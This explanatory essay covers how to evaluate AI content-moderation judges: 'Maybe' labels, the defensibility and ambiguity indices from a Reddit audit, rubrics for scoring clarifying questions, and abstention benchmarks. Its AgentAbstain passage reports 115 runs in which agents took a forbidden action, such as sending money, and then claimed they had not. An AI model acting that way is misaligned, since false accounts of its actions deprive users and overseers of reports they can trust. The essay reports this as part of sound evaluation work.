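The human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets by varying the chance that a rater who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiment therefore shows how badly forced choices can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers did collect response sets from the models, and these suggest that the problem is real. On one task about the fluency of summaries, models that gave the negative answer would also accept the positive one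 about 10 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the model.

The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "Maybe" option. A platform that already has many forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use them to correct the rest. In the experiments, 100 items with both ratings worked almost as well as complete information.

For an image judge, "Maybe" should be split into two options, one for a missing fact and one for an unclear rule. Response sets, like the guarantee of human agreement discussed earlier, can't reveal a missing fact or unclear rule that no rater notices.

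### Whether the rules support a verdict

Another approach is to check a verdict against the written rules instead of a human label. O'Herlihy and Català (*Escaping the Agreement Trap*, 2026) checked more than 193,000 moderation decisions this way, all made by a model on Reddit posts. Both researchers work at Reddit, and none of the decisions affected a live post.

A second model, the auditor, reads the post, the rules, earlier decisions and the proposed verdict. It cites a rule, checks whether the rules could also justify the opposite verdict, and assigns one of three levels:

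1. **Robustly defensible:** a rule directly and clearly supports the verdict.
2. **Plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
3. **Indefensible:** no rule supports it, or the reasoning relies on something that isn't in the rules.

The *Defensibility Index* is the share of verdicts at the first two levels. The *Ambiguity Index* is the share for which the auditor could also justify the opposite verdict.

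In a random sample of 26,902 decisions, the model had an F1 score of 45.7 percent against human moderators but a Defensibility Index of 92.3 percent. When the model left up a post that moderators had removed, the auditor found that choice defensible about 80 percent of the time. Much of the apparent error may therefore come from unwritten norms or from rules that allow either decision.

But a high index is weak evidence that a judge is good. If the rules only prohibit things, a post can be approved whenever it breaks none of them, so a model that approved everything could score well on a site where most posts are harmless. When O'Herlihy and Català gave the auditor verdicts with false justifications, the only ones it missed were approvals of posts that should have been removed. The human check also covered only 30 cases, on which the ratings of 121 people correlated at 0.66 with the auditor's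 levels.

The index also can't score abstention, because it allows only two verdicts, "remove" and "approve". Under the small rule for the torso, a judge would have to assume a purpose to reach either verdict, and a defensible decision, by definition, can't rest on premises missing from the record. A strict auditor should therefore reject both verdicts but couldn't credit a judge that abstained.

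The Ambiguity Index is more useful because it can locate policy gaps. O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community, three times, with the same rules written at three levels of detail. Ambiguity was 18.2 percent with only the rules' titles, 8.8 percent with short descriptions, and 7.4 percent with the full text, including exceptions and examples. The Defensibility Index stayed at 97 to 98 percent. Clearer rules removed much of the doubt without any change to the judge, but more detailed rules could not supply the surgeon's missing caption.

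A platform can also use the two indices to lower risk by reducing coverage. If Reddit automated decisions only in communities with a Defensibility Index of at least 90 percent and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15 percent, it would automate 78.6 percent of decisions, and 2.72 percent of those would be indefensible, compared with 5.66 percent without this restriction.

### How to score a question

A judge that asks questions needs additional scores, because a sensible question can still lead to a wrong verdict. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of health advice, has a "context-seeking" theme. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), this theme evaluates whether a model notices when important clinical details are missing and asks for them.

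Each case has its own list of criteria. As *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes, a reply gains points for including what it should and loses points for including what it should avoid. A similar list for the torso picture might give 7 points for asking why the user is sharing it and 3 for explaining why the answer matters, and subtract 5 for assuming a purpose. A judge that did all three would earn 5 of the 10 available points.

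A score on the context-seeking theme doesn't always measure how often a model asks for context. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench questions to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The summaries scored 35.2 percent on the context-seeking questions and 62.0 percent on those about emergency referrals. These scores counted only the criteria for accuracy and completeness, so 35.2 percent is not the rate at which the summaries asked for missing details.

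Other tests define a good clarifying question more precisely. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes facts from a question and records them in a checklist. One medical example has six removed facts, including a child's exact age and vital signs. Such a checklist shows whether a model asks about the right things, but a checklist for moderation should include only facts that could change the verdict.

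*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has the evaluator separate essential requests for information from merely useful ones before scoring. A model loses marks if it misses an essential request or makes it too late to inform the decision. Avoiding unnecessary requests also counts in its favor. A question can be adequate even if the patient can't answer it, and the evaluator records separately whether it was answered.

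A platform can score its judge's questions in the same way. Suppose Judge C now asks a question whenever it would have abstained:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the question needed? | 30 of 36 |
| Did it ask for the deciding fact? | 24 of those 30 |
| Did the poster reply? | 16 of those 24 |
| Was the verdict after the reply right? | 14 of those 16 |

Only 14 of the 36 questions led to a right verdict, and the separate checks show why. The largest loss came from eight posters who didn't reply, and better wording might not have changed that. If the judge had ignored most of the replies, the largest loss would appear in the last row instead.

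The platform also needs to compare these verdicts with those it would have reached without asking. If its default would have been right in eight of the 16 cases where the person replied, asking produced six more right verdicts. The platform asked 36 questions, an average of six for each additional right verdict, and six of the 36 went to people whose posts already contained enough information to decide the case.

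Scoring the final verdict is important because asking more questions doesn't always help. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites research in which telling models to ask clarifying questions worsened their performance. It also notes that evaluations have tended to grade a single reply, so they don't measure how well a model uses the answer to its question.

### Checking the labels of abstention

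All these scores depend on correct labels for whether a judge should have abstained and whether it did. AgentAbstain, the test of AI agents with pairs of similar tasks, is a useful example because a program generated its 263 pairs. Liu and colleagues used software to check the structure of the pairs and run the solution to each task that the agent should carry out. They also used a language model from a different family to grade the tasks, and another to search for counterexamples to the claim that an agent should abstain.

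Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 96, 94 and 98 percent of them as well designed. At those rates, about 5 to 16 of the 263 pairs could be flawed. That is too few to explain why every agent did badly, but enough to change the order of two agents with similar scores.

GPT-5.4 read each agent's final response to decide whether the agent had abstained. If the task involved changing something, such as sending money, a program also checked the log for the forbidden action. In 115 runs, the agent took the action and then claimed it had not. Requiring both checks to agree caught 98 of these runs. Human raters assessed the design of the tasks but not GPT-5.4's verdicts, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested.

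A moderation platform can compare its judge's statements with its own log in the same way.

AgentAbstain's main score gives credit only when a model gets every answer in a set right, as do triplet safety and RuleSafe-VL's requirement to be right under every context. Such scores can hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 percent of pairs right, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini completed 90.5 percent of the tasks it should have carried out, compared with 76.5 percent for Opus, and abstained correctly on 65.4 percent of the others, compared with 79.0 percent for Opus. A platform with few reviewers might prefer Gemini's results, and one that handles war footage might prefer those of Opus.

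### A scorecard by domain

Errors, like abstentions, can cluster in one domain. In the test of Google's summaries, the share of summaries with inaccurate or harmful content ranged from 13.0 percent for emergency referrals to 35.4 percent for questions that tested how much detail to give. The scorecard below divides Judge C's 100 invented cases into three domains. It assumes the judge asks instead of abstaining and the platform hides each picture while waiting for a reply.

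| | Medical | News | Art | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 35 | 40 | 25 | 100 |
| Macro-F1 for recognising missing facts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Coverage before asking | 46% | 65% | 88% | 64% |
| Wrong verdicts among those given | 1 of 16 | 2 of 26 | 6 of 22 | 9 of 64 |
| Questions asked | 19 | 14 | 3 | 36 |
| Questions to posters whose posts were already clear | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Permitted pictures hidden during the wait | 12 | 8 | 1 | 21 |

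Selective risk is 14 percent overall but 27 percent for art, where the judge rarely notices that a fact is missing. In medicine it makes few mistakes, but it questions a quarter of the 20 people who posted pictures it could have judged at once. A single confidence threshold for all three domains would probably make one of these problems worse, because the judge would question more surgeons if the threshold were stricter and misjudge more artists if it were looser.

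The platform should also record how long people wait and how often the judge questions the same person. It needs more than 22 verdicts on art before it relies on their error rate, since six mistakes in 22 are compatible with a true rate of about 13 to 48 percent.
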